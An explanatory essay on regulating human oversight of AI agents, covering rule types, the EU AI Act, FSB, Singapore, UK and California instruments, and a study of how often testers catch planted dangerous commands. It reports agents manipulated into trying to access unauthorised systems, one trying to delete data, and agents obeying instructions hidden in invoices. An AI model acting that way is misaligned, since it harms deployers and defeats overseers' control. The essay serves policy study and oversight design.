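# Should regulators prescribe the oversight interfaces of AI agents, or only their outcomes?

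## What are oversight interfaces, and what kinds of rule could govern them?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, making payments or sending messages, over several steps towards a goal. A system that drafts a letter to a supplier, sends it, reads the reply and changes the order is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts the letter is not. Because an agent can do damage before anyone has read its output, users usually keep some way of watching and interrupting it. The oversight interface is the part of that arrangement a person sees and can operate: approval prompts, plans, logs, alerts, and controls for stopping the agent or undoing its actions. The overseer is the person who supervises the agent through this interface, and may be a trained employee or just whoever bought the product.

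A government that wants people to supervise AI agents well can specify the interface in law, down to individual buttons. It can also require a result and let the firm design the interface, require the firm to study its own risks, or hold someone liable when things go wrong. Regulators faced the same choice with smokestacks, pipelines and food plants long before AI, and scholars of regulation have a fairly settled way of classifying the options.

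### A purchasing agent and its controls

Suppose a wholesaler has forty employees and receives about 300 invoices a month. A clerk used to compare each invoice with the order and type the payment into the bank's website. Now an AI agent opens the mailbox, reads the invoices, looks for matching orders and instructs the bank to pay. Fraudsters have long sent invoices that look like a regular supplier's, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. If the agent acts on such a note, the wholesaler loses the money and still owes the real supplier.

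The most direct safeguard is an approval prompt, a request that the overseer allow or refuse one proposed action. Before each payment, the agent stops and shows the clerk a name, an amount and an account number, so no money moves without a human decision. But 300 invoices require 300 prompts, and a prompt that shows the account number but not that it has changed since last month gives the clerk very little basis for a decision.

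The clerk could approve a plan instead. On Monday the agent lists the sixty or so payments it will make that week, and the clerk makes one decision instead of sixty. But the false invoice may arrive on Wednesday, after the approval, so whether the approval protects against it depends on what the agent may do about things that were not in the plan.

With alerts on exceptions, the agent pays routine invoices on its own and alerts the clerk only when a payment meets a listed condition, such as a new payee, a changed account or an amount above $5,000. This works well against the bank-change fraud, provided changed accounts are on the list. If the list includes only large amounts, the agent will pay a small false invoice for printer toner without alerting the clerk.

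Logs record each step the agent took and the document that step was based on, for the clerk or an auditor to read afterwards. A log can't stop the first false payment, but it is often the only way to find out how that payment happened, and it may help to prevent another.

Other controls let a person stop, limit or undo what the agent does. A stop button halts the agent mid-task. A payment limit of, say, $20,000 a day caps the loss. Payments are harder to undo, because a bank may be unable to recall a completed transfer. The designer therefore has to prepare for reversals, for instance by holding every payment to a new account for 24 hours so that the clerk can still cancel it.

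A firm can combine all of these, but they depend on human attention to very different degrees. The approval prompt is useless if the clerk approves everything, while the daily ceiling works even when the clerk is on holiday.

Oversight involves three parties: the provider, which builds the system (here a software company), the deployer, which uses it (here the wholesaler), and the overseer (here the clerk). The provider decides what the prompt can show, and the wholesaler decides whether the clerk has two hours a day or ten minutes for oversight, so a rule addressed to only one of them doesn't cover what the other controls. Someone who runs a shopping agent at home has no employer to provide training or time.

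### Four types of rule

The sorting scheme comes from Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. A committee of the US National Academies, on which Coglianese sat, adopted it in 2018 for a report on dangerous industries, and the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sets it out as two distinctions. The first is between means and ends, since a rule can require either an action or a result. The second is between narrow ("micro") and broad ("macro") rules, in the committee's terms. A narrow rule targets one contributor to the harm, or one step on the path to it, while a broad rule directs the firm's attention to the harm itself. In the US, car safety standards are narrow, with separate requirements for features such as lighting, braking and stability. Fuel economy rules are broad, because they set an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet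 and let the manufacturer choose engine size and weight.

Together, the two distinctions give four types of rule. The sample rules below, which use invented figures, show how each type could address the risk that the agent pays a fraudster.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Design rule: "Before an agent pays an account for the first time, the system must show the overseer the old and new account numbers and wait for approval." | Outcome rule: "In unannounced tests, the agent and its overseer must together stop 95 of every 100 false invoices and hold up no more than 2 of every 100 genuine ones." |
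| **Broad** | Management rule: "A firm whose agent makes payments must analyse how it could come to pay a fraudster, adopt controls, test them twice a year and correct what fails." | General duty: "The provider must make good any loss from a payment its agent makes to a fraudster." |

The outcome rule needs both a catch rate and a false alarm rate. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that oversight stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Both are needed because a clerk who refuses every payment has a perfect catch rate but a false alarm rate of 100%.

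A management rule lets a firm choose its controls but prescribes the procedure it must follow. According to the National Academies, that procedure usually includes a risk analysis, a choice of controls, a written plan, training and monitoring, and sometimes periodic audits. A firm cannot substitute other efforts for the required steps.

The general duty, though it looks the simplest, would change behaviour in this example only if it made the provider, which designs the prompt, liable for the loss. Making the wholesaler liable would add almost nothing, because the wholesaler has already lost its own money. General duties can also produce interface features that are not written into any law. The National Academies give the example of wet-floor signs, which maintenance staff put out because the owner may have to pay for a fall.

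People use "performance-based" for both outcome rules and management rules, even though management rules require no particular performance. Two people who praise "performance-based regulation" may therefore want quite different laws.

### The case for demanding results

The textbook argument for outcome rules is that a firm knows its own business better than a regulator does. The wholesaler, for example, knows its suppliers, staff and invoices. If the law fixes only the result, each firm can pick the cheapest way to reach it, and one firm may find that a 24-hour hold on new accounts works better than any number of prompts. A design rule imposes the same method on every firm, including those it doesn't suit. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, point out that such a rule can also lock in a countermeasure while the problem evolves. They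 add that a law naming a technology guarantees a market to whoever sells it, which gives sellers a reason to lobby for such laws.

American presidents have for decades favored rules that set objectives over rules that prescribe how to meet them. Bill Clinton's 1993 order on federal rulemaking (ASPE, *Executive Order #12866*) tells agencies, where feasible, to "specify performance objectives, rather than specifying the behavior or manner of compliance". Barack Obama repeated the instruction in a 2011 order (Federal Register, 2011). In February 2025, Donald Trump extended the review system built on Clinton's order to independent agencies (Federal Register, 2025). The extension covers the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, and the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks, though not its monetary policy. Both agencies could end up dealing with AI agents that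 spend money.

It is less clear how much weight the preference carries today. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, observe that the Clinton order remains in force but that newer orders have changed its effect, including one that requires agencies to repeal ten existing rules for each new one. An agency under that pressure may be more concerned with whether to write a rule at all than with which type to write. The orders also bind only federal agencies, so Congress, the states and foreign governments can still prescribe specific interface controls.

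The evidence for preferring outcome rules is also thin, though the argument from knowledge and cost is a good one. Lori Bennear and Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, knew of no systematic study that compared the costs and benefits of uniform outcome rules and design rules on the same problem. Coglianese later called the supposed superiority of outcome rules "largely theoretical, even conjectural" in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), also in The Regulatory Review, and warned that firms can game such rules.

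### The case for prescribing the design

Agencies still write design rules despite the presidents' preference for outcome rules, partly from habit and partly because design rules are easier to check. An inspector can check the sample design rule by opening the software, but checking the outcome rule requires someone to create false invoices, put them in the wholesaler's mailbox and count the results.

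Design rules also offer certainty. A firm that installs the required prompt knows that it has complied, whereas under a loosely worded outcome rule it may not know until an inspector assesses it. At a workshop of regulators and researchers described in *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), participants noted that small firms in particular may prefer to be told exactly what to do, since working out their own method costs money. The forty-person wholesaler has no expert on human attention and is unlikely to hire one.

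The difficulty of measuring outcomes is probably the strongest argument for prescription. The workshop's participants thought outcome rules worked well where a regulator can observe performance, as with a monitored smokestack, and much less well for rare disasters, where someone must predict performance from a model. Payment fraud at a single small firm falls between these cases. If the wholesaler receives two false invoices a year and its oversight catches each with a probability of one half, it will still avoid any loss in one year out of four, and its supervision that year will look excellent from outside. The sample outcome rule therefore relies on planted tests, which are harmless imitations of a dangerous action inserted without warning, instead of waiting for real fraud.

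One reply, also from the workshop, is that a prescriptive rule can give the appearance of protection when nobody may ever have examined how much protection the required feature provides. An inspector can easily check that the required prompt is on the screen without learning how many false invoices the clerk stops. Participants suggested that design rules might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology is known to work, but it is doubtful that oversight interfaces meet the second condition.

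### When the regulator knows neither the design nor the measure

A regulator needs to know the right method to write design rules, and to be able to state and measure the right result to write outcome rules. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) doubt that regulators can do either for AI in general. They argue that AI systems are too varied and change too fast for fixed designs or uniform tests, so the law should mostly require firms to manage their own risks continuously. They count the risk management provisions of the EU's AI Act as a step in this direction.

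One of Coglianese and Crum's cases involves human oversight. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its human driver, who was there to monitor the system and take over if it failed, was allegedly watching television on a phone. The car would have met a rule that required a human with working controls. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. They may be right, but that is a guess about one accident. They have better evidence from other industries, where studies found less toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses after management rules took effect.

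Their argument fits some agents better than others. They concede that an AI system with a narrow, well-defined task can face an ordinary performance test, as an AI-assisted car brake can face the test for brakes. The purchasing agent comes close to this, because it pays invoices and a false invoice is fairly easy to define. The case for a management rule is stronger for an agent that also books travel, negotiates contracts and edits the company website, because its task is much broader. But a management rule requires a regulator with enough expertise to tell a serious plan from one that sits unused, and firms with enough staff to write a serious plan.

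Hardly anyone proposes to rely on the general duty alone, and it serves mostly as a backstop to the other types of rule. Firms may underestimate the chance of an accident, or expect bankruptcy or insurance to limit what they pay, and a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent the harm.

### Most rules lie in between

Actual laws don't fit neatly into the four types. Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration used to joke that the purest performance standard was "Be safe," according to Montgomery and colleagues. Nobody could enforce that, so regulators add detail, which leaves those they regulate less freedom. In a railway example from Coglianese and colleagues, a rule could require that plants beside the track not become a fire hazard or block the view, or that they stay at least three feet away. Both versions specify a result, but the second leaves the railway little choice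 in how to achieve it.

Some outcome rules are design rules in all but wording. An American court remarked in 1988 that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights. The White House budget office considers it misleading to call a rule a performance standard when there is only one feasible way to meet it. Oversight rules can blur the same distinction. "The overseer must be able to halt the agent at any moment" reads like an outcome rule, but in practice it requires a stop button. It also covers only what the overseer could do, not what they will do on a busy Friday with forty prompts waiting.

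Lawmakers can also mix the types on purpose. A design rule may include an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if it proves that the method works equally well. Under such a clause, the wholesaler could drop the prompt for new accounts by showing that its 24-hour hold stops as many false invoices. Lawmakers can also use different types of rule for different parts of one problem. For example, American passenger trains must meet a crashworthiness standard, which is an outcome rule, and undergo inspections under a prescribed protocol, which is a design rule.

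Generic lists of advantages therefore settle little. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, complained that people lean on such lists too heavily, when results depend on the problem, the industry and the regulator's own abilities. For rules about the supervision of AI agents, four tests seem to matter most:

1. Does the rule reduce harm? For the wholesaler this means less money reaching fraudsters, at a tolerable cost in delayed payments to honest suppliers.
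2. Can a regulator check compliance, in a firm of forty people as well as in a bank?
3. Does the rule resist gaming by a firm that wants to comply as cheaply as possible and doesn't much care whether the clerk catches anything?
4. Can the law change when agents or frauds change? A prompt that suits 300 payments a month may be useless at 300 an hour, and the more exactly a statute describes the prompt, the more likely it is that someone will have to amend the statute to get rid of it.

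## What do today's rules and guidance ask of human oversight?

Very few binding rules mention AI agents by name. Legislators wrote most of the relevant law for AI systems in general, such as programs that score loan applicants, and it covers agents because they are AI systems too. In 2026 financial regulators and the government of Singapore added guidance specifically on agents, but nearly all of it is voluntary. None of these instruments sets a catch rate or a false alarm rate, so outcome rules, the kind favoured in textbooks, hardly exist in this field. Instead, the instruments combine design rules, management rules and general duties, sometimes within a single article of a statute.

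### What the EU's AI Act requires of providers

The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains the most detailed binding rules on human oversight. These rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which are mainly AI built into certain regulated products and AI used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The wholesaler's invoice agent is probably not high-risk, since paying suppliers is not on the list. But the wholesaler might also use an agent to fill warehouse jobs, one that reads applications, rejects some, ranks the rest and invites the top applicants to interviews. That agent would very likely be high-risk because it is used for hiring.

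Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, and it mentions "human-machine interface tools" as part of the means. The provider must enable the overseer to do five things:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and surprises;
2. "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, known as automation bias;
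3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The last two abilities come close to design rules. For the hiring agent, they imply one control that restores a rejected applicant and another that stops the agent before it sends more invitations. An inspector could check the screen for both, although the Act lets the provider choose their wording, position and appearance.

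The other three concern the overseer's state of mind. They look like outcome rules, where the outcome is a person who understands the system and doesn't trust it too much. But the Act contains no measure of that outcome, and it is debatable whether anyone could test for it. A provider might try to satisfy the requirement on automation bias with one sentence in the manual, while a more ambitious one might hide the agent's ranking until the manager has read the application. Article 14 does not specify which of these it requires, and it qualifies the whole list with the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate".

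The article also includes a management rule, under which oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider therefore has to analyse those things before it chooses controls. Article 9 of the Act separately requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use.

Article 14 does not generally require approval prompts. The hiring agent may reject applicants all day without a person approving any of the rejections, as long as a manager can monitor, override and stop it. The one exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This is the only design rule in the article that specifies a step and how many people must take it. EU or national lawmakers may waive it for policing, migration,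 border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

The requirements on logs are more concrete. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. For remote biometric identification, the Act also lists what the log must contain, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. The provider of a hiring agent has to work out which events to record.

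### What it requires of deployers

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", because good controls are of little use to someone who is untrained or afraid to use them. The wholesaler would need someone who knows enough about warehouse work and the agent to recognise a bad rejection, and who is allowed to overrule the agent without first asking the director.

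Article 26(2) is closest to a management rule, though a limited one. It sets conditions that the firm must arrange, but it does not limit the overseer's workload or require the firm to check whether the overseer ever catches anything. The required "support" might include enough time, but the Act does not define the term. A firm that gives a trained manager full authority but only one afternoon to review 400 applications might largely satisfy the wording, even if the manager barely reads them. Article 26(3) adds that deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources.

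Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and follow the provider's instructions for use. Because of that last duty, if the provider writes that a person should review every rejection, the wholesaler has to arrange that review. A software company may therefore write the oversight rule that the legislature left out. It may also write the rule in its own interest, since requiring constant human review makes it easier to blame the customer when something goes wrong.

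Firms that violate these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large firms and the lower for small ones. People who run a shopping agent at home have no deployer duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

### How and when the Act reaches agents

The Act does not define "AI agent". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it does not need to, because the existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover agents. The Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to an agent only if it counts as high-risk, which depends largely on the use its provider intends.

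General-purpose agents complicate this. Suppose the wholesaler buys an office agent sold for email and scheduling, and an employee tells it to screen the warehouse applicants. Under Article 25, a firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The wholesaler could then be responsible for designing an oversight interface for software it didn't write and can't change. People drafting rules for CV-sorting programs had little reason to worry about this, since users can't give a CV sorter a different task.

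The high-risk duties are also not in force yet. The original Act would have applied them from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay lets firms wait for technical standards and official guidance, both of which were late. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026, with practical examples of uses that are and are not high-risk, but the Commission has so far produced only a draft.

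Other parts of the Act already apply to agents. It prohibits AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, and the European Commission notes that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people or generate content. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must consider autonomous capabilities and use in agents when they manage risks, but this duty concerns the model and does not specify what a clerk sees on a screen. The Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary" and has sought outside help evaluating their safety and security.

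### The standard that may supply the missing detail

In European product law, the legislature often states essential requirements in general terms, and private standards bodies then write the technical detail. For the AI Act, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025.

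Once the standards bodies finish a standard and the EU cites it in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The standard is then a safe harbour, which the law accepts as sufficient but does not require. A provider that uses another method must show with its own evidence that the method meets Article 14.

A technical committee therefore makes much of the choice between design rules and outcome rules. If the finished standard describes particular controls and displays, most providers will probably build those, because arguing for an alternative costs money and carries risk. Interfaces would then be nearly as uniform as under a design rule, although legislators would not have voted on any of their features. If the standard instead requires providers to test oversight with real users and record the results,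 the vague abilities in Article 14 would become something closer to a management rule. Either version would be easier to amend than the Act, but companies that can afford to send experts to committee meetings have considerable influence over the standard's content.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance for banks

Finance has moved faster on agents than most other sectors, though with less binding instruments. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, but its decisions are not binding. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published in June, offers a "menu" of twelve practices, one of which covers human oversight. The FSB says expressly that this approach is not prescriptive.

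The draft defines oversight as meaningful if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The AI Act's list for deployers covers ability and authority but omits incentive, which may matter most. The wholesaler's clerk might be well trained and entitled to refuse a payment, but will still learn to approve payments if the director praises clearing the invoices by noon and grumbles whenever a supplier waits. The FSB suggested performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions.

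The draft then listed common forms of oversight, from human approval of every decision to a "kill switch" that halts or constrains the system. It suggested that approving every decision might suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, it instead suggested "human-in-command", where people decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits.

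But approval prompts returned in the draft's additional suggestions for agents. Firms could define which actions an agent may never take and which need human approval, especially high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original task. For financial transactions, the draft suggested:

- human approval, or authorisation by two people, above a certain value;
- no direct access for the agent to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment;
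- an audit trail of what the agent did.

These are design rules in content, though without legal force, and the invoice agent shows that their effect depends heavily on the details. As with alerts, a threshold based on value alone misses small false invoices. A ban on direct access to the bank would stop more false invoices, but the clerk would again have to type payments into the bank's website, which is the work the wholesaler bought the agent to avoid.

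Other suggestions belong under management rules. Before buying an AI system, a firm should assess how far the system's design allows effective oversight. After deployment, people who did not build the system should monitor it. The draft also proposed that firms analyse how their overseers behave and investigate "rubber-stamping", where people consistently approve what the agent recommends.

That last idea is sensible but harder to use than it looks. The wholesaler receives about 3,600 invoices a year. If two of them are false, a perfect clerk approves 99.94% of payments, while a clerk who approves everything without looking approves 100%. A manager could not tell the two clerks apart by their approval rates, and if a high rate triggered an investigation, both would be investigated. The log might help a little if it recorded how long the clerk looked at each prompt and what they opened.

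The FSB took comments until late July. GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial firms, asked it to keep to principles and not let the practices become prescriptive. In the final version, published on 15 October, the FSB nevertheless strengthened its recommendations on agents. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, as The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported from Reuters. The FSB cited the comments it had received, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

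A risk-based trigger is better than a threshold based on value alone, since it can include a changed bank account or an unfamiliar supplier. In the four-part scheme, it is a management rule that contains a design rule. Under the guidance, there should be approval points, and the firm works out where they go. What the overseer should see at those points is a separate question.

The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel procedures to them. According to The Express Tribune, the final text warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Agents therefore need a different sort of supervision. A manager can usually trust a bookkeeper who has done a task correctly for a year to keep doing so and to ask when something looks odd, but an agent may handle a thousand invoices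 correctly and then obey an instruction hidden in the next one. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

All twelve practices remain voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. This makes the guidance quicker to revise than legislation, and the FSB changed its position on agents in four months. But a bank can also ignore the triggers unless its national supervisor insists on them.

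### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, several months before the FSB's draft. Like that draft, it is voluntary, but it covers every sector and deals only with agents. Its advice falls under four headings: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to use agents responsibly.

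The framework advises firms to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, especially before actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. Reversibility is a useful test for the wholesaler, and it is distinct from the value of a transaction. A payment to a new account is hard to recall whatever its size, while a large order to a regular supplier may be easy to cancel the next morning. The framework also warns about automation bias and advises firms to audit whether their human oversight still works over time.

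Singapore and the FSB give firms much the same advice, which is to choose approval points according to risk and then check on the people who do the approving. Both texts are advisory, so neither needed enforcement standards. A supervisor who wanted to make the advice binding would have to decide what counts as a bad choice of approval point and how much auditing is enough.

### Britain's outcomes-based approach

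The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, has mostly declined to write special rules for AI and relies on existing ones. It relies most on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". It also uses the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for particular parts of a firm.

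In July 2026, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report commissioned by the FCA's board, concluded that this approach was sound and that there was no need to rush into writing rules. The review drew on 140 written submissions. Respondents did not want a different system, but they wanted to know how to interpret the present one as AI takes on more of the work. Their wish for clarity is slightly awkward for supporters of broad duties, because certainty about what to do is the main strength of a design rule. Firms also have a reason to prefer flexible rules, so their support for the existing system is weak evidence that it protects customers.

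The label "outcomes-based" can mislead here because "good outcomes for retail customers" is much broader than a measurable result such as a catch rate. In the four-part scheme, it is a general duty. Suppose a bank's agent moves a customer's savings into an unsuitable account. The FCA could ask whether the customer got a good outcome and which executive was responsible, whatever the approval screen looked like. The bank therefore has a reason to care whether its oversight works, not just whether it exists, but it gets little guidance on how to build it.

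Mills describes the changing human role as a spectrum with five positions. People start as operators who use AI as a tool, then become collaborators who plan and act with it. In the third position, AI gives advice and the human decides. People then become approvers, who authorise actions the AI has prepared, and finally observers, who watch the results while the AI acts continuously within agreed limits. Approval prompts belong to the approver's role, while alerts, spending limits and stop controls suit the observer. A law that required a prompt before every action would keep people in the approver's role even when an agent could safely act with a person as observer. If the law required no prompts, firms would decide when it is safe for people to move from approving to observing.

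The review acknowledges that accountability becomes harder to trace as models change and firms rely on outside suppliers. A duty on regulated financial firms also doesn't protect people when a technology company's general-purpose agent moves their savings badly. About 26% of the British consumers surveyed trusted general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, though few realised that the formal routes to compensation would not apply.

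The FCA has since added guidance without changing its general approach. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision and from tests with firms. In late November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Published examples of good practice can work like an informal safe harbour. A cautious bank will copy whatever the regulator has praised, so the FCA may end up shaping interfaces it never prescribed.

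### Doubts at the Bank of England

The Bank of England has been more openly sceptical about the "human in the loop", a person who must approve what a system does. In February, members of its AI Consortium, a forum of outside experts, said this arrangement may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). By May, executives of both the Bank and the FSB were suggesting that retaining overall accountability matters more (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, 2026).

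Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech to central bankers, that existing frameworks did not anticipate autonomous agents. She also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action is "unlikely to be realistic" (quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*).

The arithmetic supports this. If the clerk needs thirty seconds to check an invoice properly, checking 300 invoices a month takes two and a half hours, which a small firm can manage. At 300 an hour, the same care would require two and a half clerks doing nothing else, and the wholesaler would be better off without the agent. But Breeden's remark is about *all* actions. It does not rule out prompts before a few dangerous ones, so it fits quite well with the risk-based triggers that the FSB adopted four months later.

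Accountability is only a partial substitute. It identifies who will answer for a false payment and may lead that person to invest in better controls, but someone still has to choose those controls. In extracts published by the law firm Burges Salmon, Breeden acknowledged some of these open questions, including how users can securely consent to what an agent does, especially across many transactions, and who is liable when a transaction is mistaken or fraudulent.

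The Bank is also interested in at least one specific control, the trading kill switch, as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reported in July 2026. Officials who doubt that people can approve every action may still want a guaranteed way to stop everything, because a kill switch requires a human decision only in an emergency, rather than all day as prompts do. But a switch limits damage that is already under way, so it would not have protected the wholesaler from the false payment.

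### When does a human count as involved?

Privacy law gives people certain rights when a machine makes an important decision about them, so it has to define when a decision still counts as human. Firms can often avoid the extra duties that come with these rights by putting a person into the process, so the definition of that person's role is very important.

California has the most exact definition of human involvement. Regulations from the state's privacy agency, in force since January 2026, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and healthcare. Businesses must meet the requirements for this technology by January 2027. A human counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret and use the output, "review and analyze" it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to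 change the decision. Otherwise, the business must tell people in advance, explain how the technology works on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

California's test, unlike most of the other instruments, covers what an overseer does as well as what the overseer must be able to do. Suppose the wholesaler's manager has good controls, good training and full authority, but accepts the hiring agent's rejections without opening one application. Article 14 of the AI Act is satisfied, because the controls exist. Article 26(2) may well be satisfied too, because the manager is competent and has authority. But if the wholesaler is large enough for California's privacy law to apply, there was no human involvement under the state's definition, because nobody reviewed or analysed anything.

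The test is still limited to decisions about people, taken one at a time, so it doesn't cover an agent that pays invoices or deletes files. A business may also automate fully, with no human involved, if it accepts the extra duties. And a regulator would need evidence of what happened between the arrival of the output and the click, which depends on how much can be learned from the logs.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a looser phrase, treating a significant decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. People affected by such a decision have a right to information, to make their case, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. The Act does little to define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, issued a call for evidence in October 2026, so the official interpretation may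 still develop.

### Who prescribes what

The table places each instrument under the type it most resembles. Several contain more than one.

| Instrument | Force | Who must act | What it prescribes for oversight | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, high-risk systems only | Provider | Ability to understand, override and stop; two-person check for remote biometric matches | Design rule, with unmeasured outcomes and a management element |
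| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Same dates and systems | Deployer | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | Management rule |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft; would be optional | Provider | Detail on logging, transparency and oversight | Safe harbour |
| FSB practices | Voluntary | Financial firms | Risk-based triggers for approval; closer oversight of riskier uses | Management rule |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Firms that build or use agents | Approval checkpoints; audits of oversight | Management rule |
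| FCA approach | Consumer Duty binding, AI examples advisory | Financial firms | Good outcomes for customers; accountable executives | General duty |
| California's privacy regulations | Binding; compliance by January 2027 | Larger businesses | Human must interpret, review and be able to change the decision | Design rule for the human's task, as a condition of exemption |
| UK data protection law | Binding | Organisations that decide about people | "Meaningful" human involvement, or safeguards instead | Unmeasured outcome, as a condition of exemption |

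## How well do people oversee agents through approval prompts?

The FSB and Singapore's government advise firms to choose points at which an agent must wait for a person's approval. These approvals help only if the person pays attention, and attention tends to fall as prompts repeat, which is known as approval fatigue. In 2026, several research groups and one large AI company measured how much overseers catch. Many of their subjects were programmers, whose agents can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

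### One dangerous command

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled test of those prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

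Anthropic compared the testers with a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks the actions an agent proposes. In a setting called "auto mode", the classifier handles most approvals instead of the user. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%).

The classifier alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6. The other figures follow by subtraction.

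| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the human or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, so adding the human would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. This assumes that people would behave the same with the classifier in place, but they might relax because they trust it to catch what they miss.

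People also stopped a smaller share of the commands that the classifier missed (6 of 116, or 5%) than of those it caught (about 15%). Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that commands which get past the classifier tend to get past people too.

The protection a classifier provides depends heavily on whether people can overrule it. If the classifier only flagged commands and people made the final decisions as they did in the study, they would approve 800 of the 937 flagged commands, and the catch rate would fall to 13%. A law requiring that a human have the final say could therefore remove nearly all the classifier's protection, unless people examine commands much more closely when software has already flagged them.

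As testers tired, the share of dangerous commands they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, since even fresh testers approved roughly five in six. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to a conflict of roles, in which users pursue their own goal with the agent while judging whether each of its steps is safe. Prompts mostly get in the way of a tester trying to finish a coding task.

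### How much the laboratory distorts

Anthropic ran the study, sells the product, and gains if customers let its agents work longer without interruption. The study had more than a thousand testers, so chance is a minor concern. A bigger one is that the testers had nothing to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and no real project was at risk.

Research on browser security warnings shows how much a laboratory setting can affect people's responses. Browsers show a certificate warning when a site can't prove its identity with a valid certificate. In a 2009 laboratory study, between 55% and 100% of participants clicked past these warnings, depending on the browser and the site. When other researchers repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

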